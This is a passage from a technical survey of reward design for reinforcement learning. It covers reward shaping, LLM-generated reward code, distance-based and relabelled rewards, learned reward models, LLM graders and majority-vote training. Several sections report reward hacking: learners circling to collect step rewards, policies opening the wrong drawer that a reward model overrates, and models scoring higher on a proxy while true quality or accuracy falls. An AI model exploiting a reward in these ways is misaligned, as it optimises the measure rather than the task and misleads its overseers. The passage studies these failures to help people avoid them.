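The next experiment used a corridor of 60 cells. The simplest good reward was 1 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. Raising the reward at every third cell from −1 to −0.7 gave the learner more frequent signs of progress but slowed it down. Rewards that increased towards the goal sped it up.

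Sowerby and colleagues explain such differences partly by how far ahead a learner has to look, which they measure as the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still optimal. This was 0.924 for the simple reward, 0.951 with equal rewards at every third cell and 0.823 with rising ones. They also consider the gap in value between the best action and the second best, which potential-based shaping can't widen because it subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state. But shaping can reduce how far ahead the learner has to look, as V\* does in the short corridor.

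Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved that prior knowledge of this kind can reduce the number of attempts needed. They assume that the designer has a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's optimal value, and that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. Their algorithm doesn't add F to the reward. It builds on a method that explores by giving a bonus to rarely tried actions, and uses the estimate in two ways:

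- It scales the bonus by Ṽ instead of by the highest return imaginable, so the bonuses for unpromising states fade sooner.
- It caps its own estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). If Ṽ is 0.2 and β is 2, the state can't be worth more than 0.4, and a learner that can get 0.5 elsewhere has no reason to explore it.

Gupta and colleagues show that regret, measured here as reward lost relative to the best policy, has two parts. One grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The other grows with its square root, as it would without shaping, but depends only on the states that the estimate could not rule out. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 episodes, the logarithm grows by half while the square root grows tenfold, so ruling out states makes a large difference in the long run. If a learner starts in the middle of a maze, a good estimate can rule out the half that leads away from the goal.

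The proof applies only to this algorithm and to tasks with a limited number of states, so it doesn't show how much ordinary shaping helps a neural network. Gupta and colleagues also say that designers rarely use potential-based shaping. Designers usually adjust rewards by hand and accept the risk of changing the best policy.

### Shaping code written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the shaping rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on small grid puzzles such as DoorKey, where the learner has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a description of each puzzle and wrote a Python function that computed the rewards. In a second version, the learner trained briefly with the function, and the model revised it up to three times using the results and automatic warnings about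 likely faults.

The table shows success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Puzzle | No shaping | Code written once | Code revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most on the first two puzzles, where the learner rarely succeeded without it and the task had clear intermediate steps. On the other two, every form of shaping did worse than no shaping.

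The generated code often had the same fault as the bicycle reward. One function for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the learner walked in circles, succeeding in only about 5% of episodes. With a discount of 0.99, stepping forward forever would give a discounted total of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1.

The quality of the code varied greatly. Wang and colleagues estimate that 96% of the variation in DoorKey results came from which function the model happened to write and little came from the training itself, although the margin of error is wide (66% to 100%).

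It is less clear that the revisions caused the improvement. When the model received only the numerical results, the revised code scored 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a general list of common faults raised these scores to 87.6% and 70.7%, close to the full method. Wang and colleagues then gave three models the list before their first attempt and tested them on both puzzles. None of the six comparisons showed a reliable advantage for revising the code. Much of the benefit may therefore come from warning the model in advance about faults such as rewarding every step.

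Nothing requires this code to follow the potential-based form, so it can change the best policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes the same criticism of Eureka and Text2Reward, two earlier systems that generate reward code. It proposes asking the language model to score each state from 0 to 1 and using the score as the potential. Bad scores can then slow learning, but they can't make pacing or circling better than finishing.

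Several other systems use a model's judgement in this way. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) takes its potential from a language model's measure of progress, and *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) does something similar for robots that handle objects. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving the potential during training, which Devlin and Kudenko's result allows.

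The guarantee still depends on how the system uses the scores. Suppose a language model scores a state at 0.6 when the learner arrives and rescores it at 0.4 when the learner leaves. The two potentials no longer cancel, so the learner gains 0.2 from the visit, before discounting. If the scores differ in this way every time, returning to the state repeatedly could earn more reward than reaching the goal. The system can prevent this by storing the score on arrival and reusing it when the learner leaves.

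## Rewarding closeness to a goal state

When a robot arm has to push a box to a marked spot, or a learner has to cross a maze, nobody can label the correct actions, but the distance to the goal is easy to measure. The negative of that distance therefore seems an obvious reward. It works well in open space, but a single wall can make it misleading.

One example is a U-shaped corridor with a wall between its two arms. The learner starts at the end of one arm, and the goal is 2 metres away in a straight line, at the end of the other. At 1 metre per step, the only route takes four steps along the first arm, two across the bend and four back along the second.

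| Steps taken along the route | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the goal (metres) | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.83 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Steps left | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every route to the goal first increases the distance, and the learner isn't closer than when it started until the ninth step. If an attempt that reaches the goal earns 1 and any other attempt earns minus its final distance, staying at the start earns −2 and ending at the bend earns −4.47. Training therefore teaches the learner to stay at the start. Staying there is a *local optimum*, a policy that does better than any similar policy but isn't the best one.

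Reaching the goal is still the best policy if the learner can do it reliably. But if its failed trips end at the bend, setting out is better than staying put only if more than 45% of its trips succeed.

The designer could instead use minus the distance as a potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, walking to the goal is worth 2.39 and pushing against the wall forever is worth 2. But each push gives an immediate reward of 0.2, while the first four steps along the corridor give rewards of -0.01, -0.31, -0.42 and -0.42. A Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will therefore keep pushing, as in the straight corridor.

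Occasional random actions don't help much. If the learner acts at random on one step in ten and has four directions to choose from, the chance of four random moves in a row in the right direction is about 4 in 10 million.

### Paired attempts

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, use the learner's own attempts to find out where it is getting stuck. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, works as follows:

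1. The learner makes two attempts from the same start at the same goal.
2. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1. Any other attempt earns its distance from the place where its partner ended, minus its distance from the goal, up to a maximum of 0.
3. The attempt that ended farther from the goal always contributes to the update. The closer one contributes only if it reached the goal or ended within a distance ε of its partner.

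In the U-shaped corridor, suppose the partner stayed at the start:

| Steps taken along the route | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from plain distance | −2.00 | −2.24 | −2.83 | −4.47 | −4.00 | 1 |
| Reward with a partner at the start | −2.00 | −1.24 | −0.83 | −0.47 | 0 | 1 |

The paired reward never falls along the route, so the learner has an incentive to leave the start. But when one attempt reaches the bend, the reward for an attempt that stays at the start also rises, from −2 to 0. The method therefore usually leaves the attempt closer to the goal out of the update.

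When the partner reaches the goal, the two distances cancel, so any failure earns 0. The reward therefore becomes an ordinary binary reward as the learner improves.

Trott and colleagues first tested the method on a 10-by-10 maze in which the learner saw its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the walls. With plain distance as the reward, the learner always got stuck in the corridor at the top of the maze. It found the goal in all five runs when trained with paired attempts. Hindsight relabelling, which learns from a binary reward, succeeded in one run of five, and a bonus for surprising experiences did no better.

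The results were similar when a simulated four-legged robot had to walk around a U-shaped maze. The plain distance reward failed again, and paired attempts succeeded in every run. The robot found the goal in two of five runs with the surprise bonus and in three with hindsight relabelling, but neither method reached a high success rate.

Rewarding closeness to the goal can leave a learner stuck even when there are no walls in its way. In another task, the learner moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. If the picture has 10 lit pixels, switching on a random pixel of a blank grid is right only 6% of the time. The learner trained on plain distance soon stopped switching pixels at all. In a similar task in the game Minecraft, it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 attempts. Training with paired attempts solved both problems, although a learner trained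 with hindsight relabelling also learned the pixel task quickly.

The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to the choice of ε. In the 10-by-10 maze, low values made the learner spread out without getting much closer to the goal, while high values let it get stuck in the top corridor again. Fewer values of ε worked as the arms of a U-shaped maze grew longer. The method also needs control over where attempts start, although *Keeping Your Distance* reports that pairs of attempts with slightly different starts did at least as well on two tasks.

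### Relabelling failures as successes

A failed attempt still shows how to reach the place where it ended. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method (HER) uses this idea to learn from binary rewards without measuring progress:

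1. The policy receives a goal along with the current state, so a single network can pursue many goals.
2. The learner attempts a goal and stores each step with its reward.
3. It stores the same steps again with a different goal, such as the state in which the attempt ended, and recalculates the rewards. The failure is now a success.
4. It trains on a random mixture of original and relabelled steps.

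This requires an *off-policy* method such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that the learner chose while pursuing another goal.

In the first test, the learner had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 for every step before the strings matched. A 40-bit string has about a trillion possible values, so random flipping has almost no chance of producing a match. The learner solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

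Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The algorithm learned none of these tasks without HER and all three almost perfectly with it, although half of the training attempts at lifting began with the box already in the gripper. Relabelling each step with four or eight states from later in the same attempt worked best. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in all 5 after retraining with noise added to its observations.

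They also replaced the binary reward with several rewards based on distance to the goal. The learner failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggest this may be because a clumsy push usually moves the box the wrong way and lowers the reward, so the learner stops touching the box. This matches what happened with the pixels and the blocks.

HER is still the most common relabelling method, according to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026). It needs a binary reward for each goal and a rule that maps each state to the goal it achieves. It also relies on chance to bring the learner near the goals that matter, as *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out. In the U-shaped corridor, early attempts all end in the first arm, so relabelling teaches the learner to reach places there. The network may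 well learn to head straight for a goal, which takes the learner into the wall.

Later methods keep the relabelling but change how the learner uses it. Goal-conditioned supervised learning, described in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), treats relabelled attempts as demonstrations and copies them. Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates how reachable a goal is using a score trained to distinguish states reached later in the same attempt from unrelated ones. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) relabels an attempt with a set of acceptable goals instead of a single state.

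Spoken or written instructions are harder to relabel, because no simple rule turns a video of a robot into the instruction it carried out. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to write the new instruction. Suppose a robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead. From the video, the model generates "put the tape in the bowl", or "nothing" if the robot only moved about. The model then scores every attempt in the group on the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unclear cases, and GRPO compares the attempts as usual.

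On simulated tasks that differed from the robot's earlier training, the method reached GRPO's final performance in 6 training steps, while GRPO took about 30. The method kept 70% to 80% of groups, while GRPO discarded most of its groups because the rewards within each group were nearly equal. On a physical robot that never succeeded at first, 160 attempts raised the success rate to 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO.

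Random rewards also make the rewards in a group unequal, but they helped very little. In a microwave-closing task, shuffling the new instructions between groups lowered the success rate from 94% to 0%. The benefit therefore depends on matching each instruction to what the robot did. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little to learn from when the robot keeps repeating the same failure.

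### Distance in steps

In the U-shaped corridor, every correct move reduces the number of steps left by one, so rewarding that reduction creates no dead end. But this number is hard to find without already knowing the route.

One way to estimate the distance to a goal state is to learn it from recordings. If a learner passed through one state and reached another 7 steps later, that pair of states gets the label 7. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) describes a method by Hartikainen and colleagues that trains a network on such labels. They define the distance from state s to state g as the average number of steps a policy takes between them, counting only episodes in which it visits s and then g.

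Under this definition, a learner that wanders for 40 steps before reaching a goal 10 steps away will record a distance of 40. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) therefore distinguishes the distance under the policy that collected the data from the distance under the best policy. The definition also ignores failures. If a robot can jump a gap in one step but falls in on 99% of attempts, the recorded distance across the gap is still 1.

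*Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) argues that a useful distance must satisfy the *triangle inequality*, meaning that going from a to c can't be harder than going from a to b and then from b to c. A network with this rule built in can combine separate attempts. If one recording reaches the middle of the bend in 5 steps and another goes from there to the goal in 5, the whole trip takes at most 10 steps, even if no attempt ever completed it. The distance can differ by direction, since jumping off a ledge may take one step and climbing back up may take twenty.

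Recent work on *world models* shows how much the choice of distance can matter. A world model is a network that predicts the result of a sequence of actions. It usually represents each camera image as a list of numbers, called a *latent*. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and chooses one whose predicted final latent is closest to the goal's latent. The distance guides this search the way a reward guides training, although the planner doesn't train a policy.

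*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied the LeWM model on a task with two rooms and a doorway. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the straight-line distance between latents ranked positions well. In one example, its rank correlation with the length of the shortest path was 0.91 within that range but −0.17 over both rooms. The planner succeeded 91% of the time when the goal was 25 recorded steps away and 27% when it was 75 steps away. In every failure, the planner got stuck in a region that was far from the goal but had a low latent distance to it.

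Their remedy links the latents of training images to their near neighbours and measures distance as the shortest path through the resulting network. This raised the success rate at 75 steps from 27% to 95%. With a two-jointed arm, success at the farthest goals rose from 81% to nearly 100%. On two tasks that involved moving objects, success at the farthest goals rose by 16 and 15 percentage points, though attempts still failed often with either distance. Because the network links images with similar latents, even if their states are more than one step apart, images from opposite sides of a very thin wall could in principle become neighbours.

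Better predictions alone don't solve the problem. You et al. found that their distance measure still did better when a simulator replaced the model's predictions, and *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports failures on distant goals even when predictions are exact. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate network to estimate time to the goal. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) changes the latents so that straight-line distance better matches distance along the path. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the distance with a learned value function, which nearly solved the two-room task for goals 25 steps away.

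### Progress judged by pretrained models

Learning to estimate the number of steps left to the goal requires recordings that together cover the path from start to goal, even if no single recording covers all of it. A pretrained model may be able to judge progress without them, because its training data included many half-open drawers and it learned that a half-open drawer is closer to being open than a shut one is.

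*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tested this with small vision-language models, which chose the image closer to the goal from each pair. A network turned these choices into a potential. On seven simulated robot tasks, the models were right between 47.7% and 75.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. The potential sped up learning on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where the model did no better than chance. Using the same kind of judgements directly as rewards interfered with learning on three tasks.

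In another test, an artificial judge gave the wrong answer every time. The learner was slow at first but still ended up ahead of one with no shaping. Accurate judgements therefore don't account for all of the benefit, and the paper suggests that even a wrong potential may lead the learner to explore more efficiently.

Larger models can judge progress much more accurately in text. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave seven pretrained models pairs of partly completed household or science tasks. The models chose the one with more progress 92.5% of the time on average, and matched a task to the right milestone on a list 74.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then trained three language models with rewards for changes in milestone. Success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with GRPO using only the final outcome.

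However, they wrote the milestones from a successful expert solution to each task, so the method needs more than a known goal. They also discount later rewards more heavily than the potential-based formula allows, which removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. For example, if progress rises by 0.4 at one step and falls by 0.4 at the next, and the extra discount is 0.5, the first action still receives a credit of 0.2.

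Models that judge videos of real robots make more obvious mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer. It gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged.

Errors can also stay hidden while the success rate rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot policy to open the middle of several drawers, using the success probability from the reward model Robometer as the reward. They compared this with a simulator's exact measure of completion. The table shows how often the robot opened the right drawer and how often it failed by opening the wrong one.

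| Reward | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, physical robot | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Exact completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer had looked reliable before training. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

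As with similarity rewards, training makes an outcome more common if that outcome scores higher than the ones it can replace. Suppose the right drawer scores 0.8, the wrong drawer 0.75 and everything else 0.1. At the starting rates in simulation, the average score is about 0.31, so training reinforces both drawers, even though the right one scores higher. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted would go wrong, and removed the error in the other two.

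The last row of the table shows their repair. Before Robometer scores an attempt, a program redraws the video frames so that every object the instruction doesn't mention is back in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looks like progress. The repair needs no labels, but it needs a way to redraw the scene, which is easy in a simulator and much harder with footage from a real kitchen.

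## Rewards when nobody holds the correct answer

A letter of condolence has no stored answer or goal state to check against, so a designer who wants to reward good letters needs another way to score them. The designer can train a model on people's comparisons of letters or have a language model grade each letter. For questions with short answers, designers can also reward agreement among the learner's attempts.

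### Scores learned from comparisons

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, and picks the better response. Designers then train a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a score r, to predict these choices. They usually assume the *Bradley–Terry* formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points more, 95%. Training raises the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made. The trained model can then score a single response, and this score becomes the reward. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

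Under this formula, an even split of votes means that two responses are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may also split evenly because they missed the difference. Xing's model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = β × (true difference in quality) + η

where P is the probability of choosing A. The true difference is the one the annotator would see after weighing everything relevant. β measures how much of it the annotator notices, and η covers habits such as favouring a familiar format.

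Suppose one of two medical answers contains a dangerous but subtle mistake, so the true difference between them is 4, and hurried annotators have a β of 0.05. They choose the safe answer 55% of the time. Annotators with a β of 1 would choose the better of two nearly equal answers just as often if the difference were 0.2. The reward model therefore learns the same small gap in both cases.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In an example based on Xing's, A is the best response, B is second and C is worst:

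| Comparison | Share of votes for the better response |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

The majority picks the better response in every pair. But with 100 votes on each pair, A wins 120 votes in total and B wins 128, because C's faults are much easier to notice next to B than next to A. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins. It gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0, so training on this reward would favour B, the second-best response.

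More votes of the same kind don't fix this. Xing proves that if β and η can differ between pairs, any ranking is consistent with the votes. Even when β is known and η is zero, low attention greatly increases the number of votes needed. To decide which of two responses is better with at most a 5% chance of error, a designer needs at least 81 votes if β times the true difference is 0.2, and at least 8,100 if it is 0.02.

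Xing also checked 15,001 votes on 32 language models from the website Chatbot Arena for inconsistencies that no set of scores can explain. These made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically clear but small, and it might come from pooling different prompts and voters rather than from limited attention. A single score per model therefore describes these votes quite well. However, this is only weak evidence that voters notice mistakes, since the mistakes they overlook need not make the votes inconsistent.

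### Over-optimising a learned score

A reward model can also be accurate on ordinary responses but wrong about the unusual ones that training produces. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the resulting decline in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels.

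They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gold score:

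- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, it peaks at 1.0 with about 150 responses and drops to 0.75 with about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

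Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. True quality then rises half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

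They give the best-of-n answers to a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Single questions are noisier than the average, but this one also shows a weakness of the method. The gold model scores the pothole above the usual answer, the sponge. The gold model is also learned and makes errors, so the experiment measures the gap between two models but not the gap between the gold model and people.

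Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline. A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, and worked much like stopping early. Designers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from retraining. Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same formula describes them.

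The closest recent experiment is Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. They also prove a limit on the gain in true quality in a simplified setting:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the designer allows, σ is the spread in quality among responses, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Optimisation here resembles picking the best of n random draws, where the quality of the best draw improves only with the square root of log n. The comparisons also help only with the responses they cover.

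The highest gold score in the experiments grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. The formula also suggests allowing a divergence of about log(pM), which with p = 1 would rise from 6.4 to 12.6 over the same range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), but M and √M fitted far worse. The same pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

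Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model without training a policy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that accuracy declined during GRPO training on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

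### Grades from a language model

A language model can replace the annotators who compare responses, or the reward model itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes both uses. When a language model replaces the reward model, it reads the prompt, the response and some instructions, and its output becomes the reward.

The simplest instruction is to give a mark from 1 to 10. A *rubric* instead lists criteria with weights. For a condolence letter, the criteria might be naming the right person (weight 3), including a specific memory (2) and avoiding advice (1). A letter that meets only the first two earns 5/6. The rubric makes the grade easier to check, but the reward covers only what the designer thought to list. A cold letter could meet all three criteria, and a model can learn to earn points from the easy ones, as it did with partial credit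 for programs.

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask the grader whether the reasoning is correct and use its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The reward is

1 / (1 + (P(No) / P(Yes))^(1/τ))

and they set it to 0 if it falls below a threshold. With P(Yes) = 0.6 and P(No) = 0.2, the reward is 0.75 at τ = 1 and 0.9 at τ = 0.5. The grader only has to produce one token, so this is much cheaper than having it write out an assessment.

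Before training, they measured how closely several kinds of grade agreed with a check against the stored answer on two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Grade | Grader sees the reference | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | Llama3.1-8B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on a scale | Yes | 86.5 | 72.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
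| Rubric | No | 74.5 | 57.5 | 82.0 | 62.0 |
| Probability of "Yes" | No | 88.0 | 82.0 | 93.0 | 87.5 |

The probability of "Yes" agreed best with the stored answers, although the grader never saw them. The rubric may look worse than it should, because Shen and colleagues used a simplified version without detailed criteria for each question. The choice of grader changed the rubric results by 17 to 20 points.

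With a strong grader, training on this reward alone worked about as well as training on stored answers, and better once there were enough extra questions without answers. Combining the two worked best. But mathematics is easy to grade because the grader can redo the calculation. The same comparison isn't possible for condolence letters, where the closest thing to a stored answer is another person's opinion. The grader is also learned, so, as with a reward model, a policy can learn to produce responses that the grader overrates.

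### Agreement among the learner's own answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, dispensed with the outside judge. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions of a test without the answers:

1. The model answers each question 64 times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. An attempt earns 1 if it matches this label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the model using 32 of the attempts, and the process repeats.

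| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

The models were trained on the same questions that appear in the table, but Qwen also improved on mathematics tests it wasn't trained on. Its gain on MATH-500 was close to that of a model trained on the true answers.

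Voting helps because a model's most common answer can be correct even when most of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and spreads the other 80% thinly over many wrong answers. The vote picks the correct answer, and training makes it more common. If the model is instead right 45% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 55%, the vote usually picks the wrong answer. Training then makes that answer more common, and so more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle. So the method does harm when the model's wrong answers are mostly the same, even if its accuracy is fairly high.

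Zuo and colleagues give another reason for their success, which they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the voted labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is because a wrong answer correctly earns 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong.

This explanation is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the correct answer is 6, and a hundred attempts give 7 five times, 6 three times and many other answers no more than twice each. The most common answer, 7, becomes the label. The 92 scattered answers rightly earn 0, so 92% of the rewards are correct, yet training reinforces only 7. Voting marks every correct answer wrong, so J in the formula for checker errors is negative, and training on that question pushes the model toward a wrong answer. The improvement has to come from questions where the vote is right, and from skills learned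 there that carry over to the others.

Some evidence suggests that skills do carry over. If training only made each model's most frequent answers more common, its single-attempt accuracy could not exceed the accuracy of its original votes. On AIME, single-attempt accuracy ended at 40.2%, only slightly above the original votes' 37%. But on AMC, a smaller Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original votes.

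When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, the accuracy gains shrank as the problems got harder, from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote keeps only the most common answer and discards all other information about the answers, so a 34-to-30 result counts as much as a unanimous one.

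Later work tries to make the labels more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong and learns which answers to avoid. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses an external tool to check the answers, which can correct a wrong majority answer but works only where such a tool exists. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacked a formal account of when these labels can be trusted.

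### Gains from rewards without information

Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with agreement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, including random ones, and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority vote | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
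| Random | 21.4 |
| Using the right format | 13.8 |

Training Qwen 2.5 with random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from training with rewards based on true answers. The model already had a useful habit of reasoning by writing out Python code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training on spurious rewards raised the share of responses using code from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose along with it.

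*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to *clipping*, a limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but the limit holds back unlikely tokens more, so the model's existing habits can grow stronger.

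Other researchers dispute this. According to Gupta and Joshi, one group suspects that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another group calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and finds gains in some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, which can steady training but doesn't replace an informative reward.

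*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2, an openly documented model, with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction seems to elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

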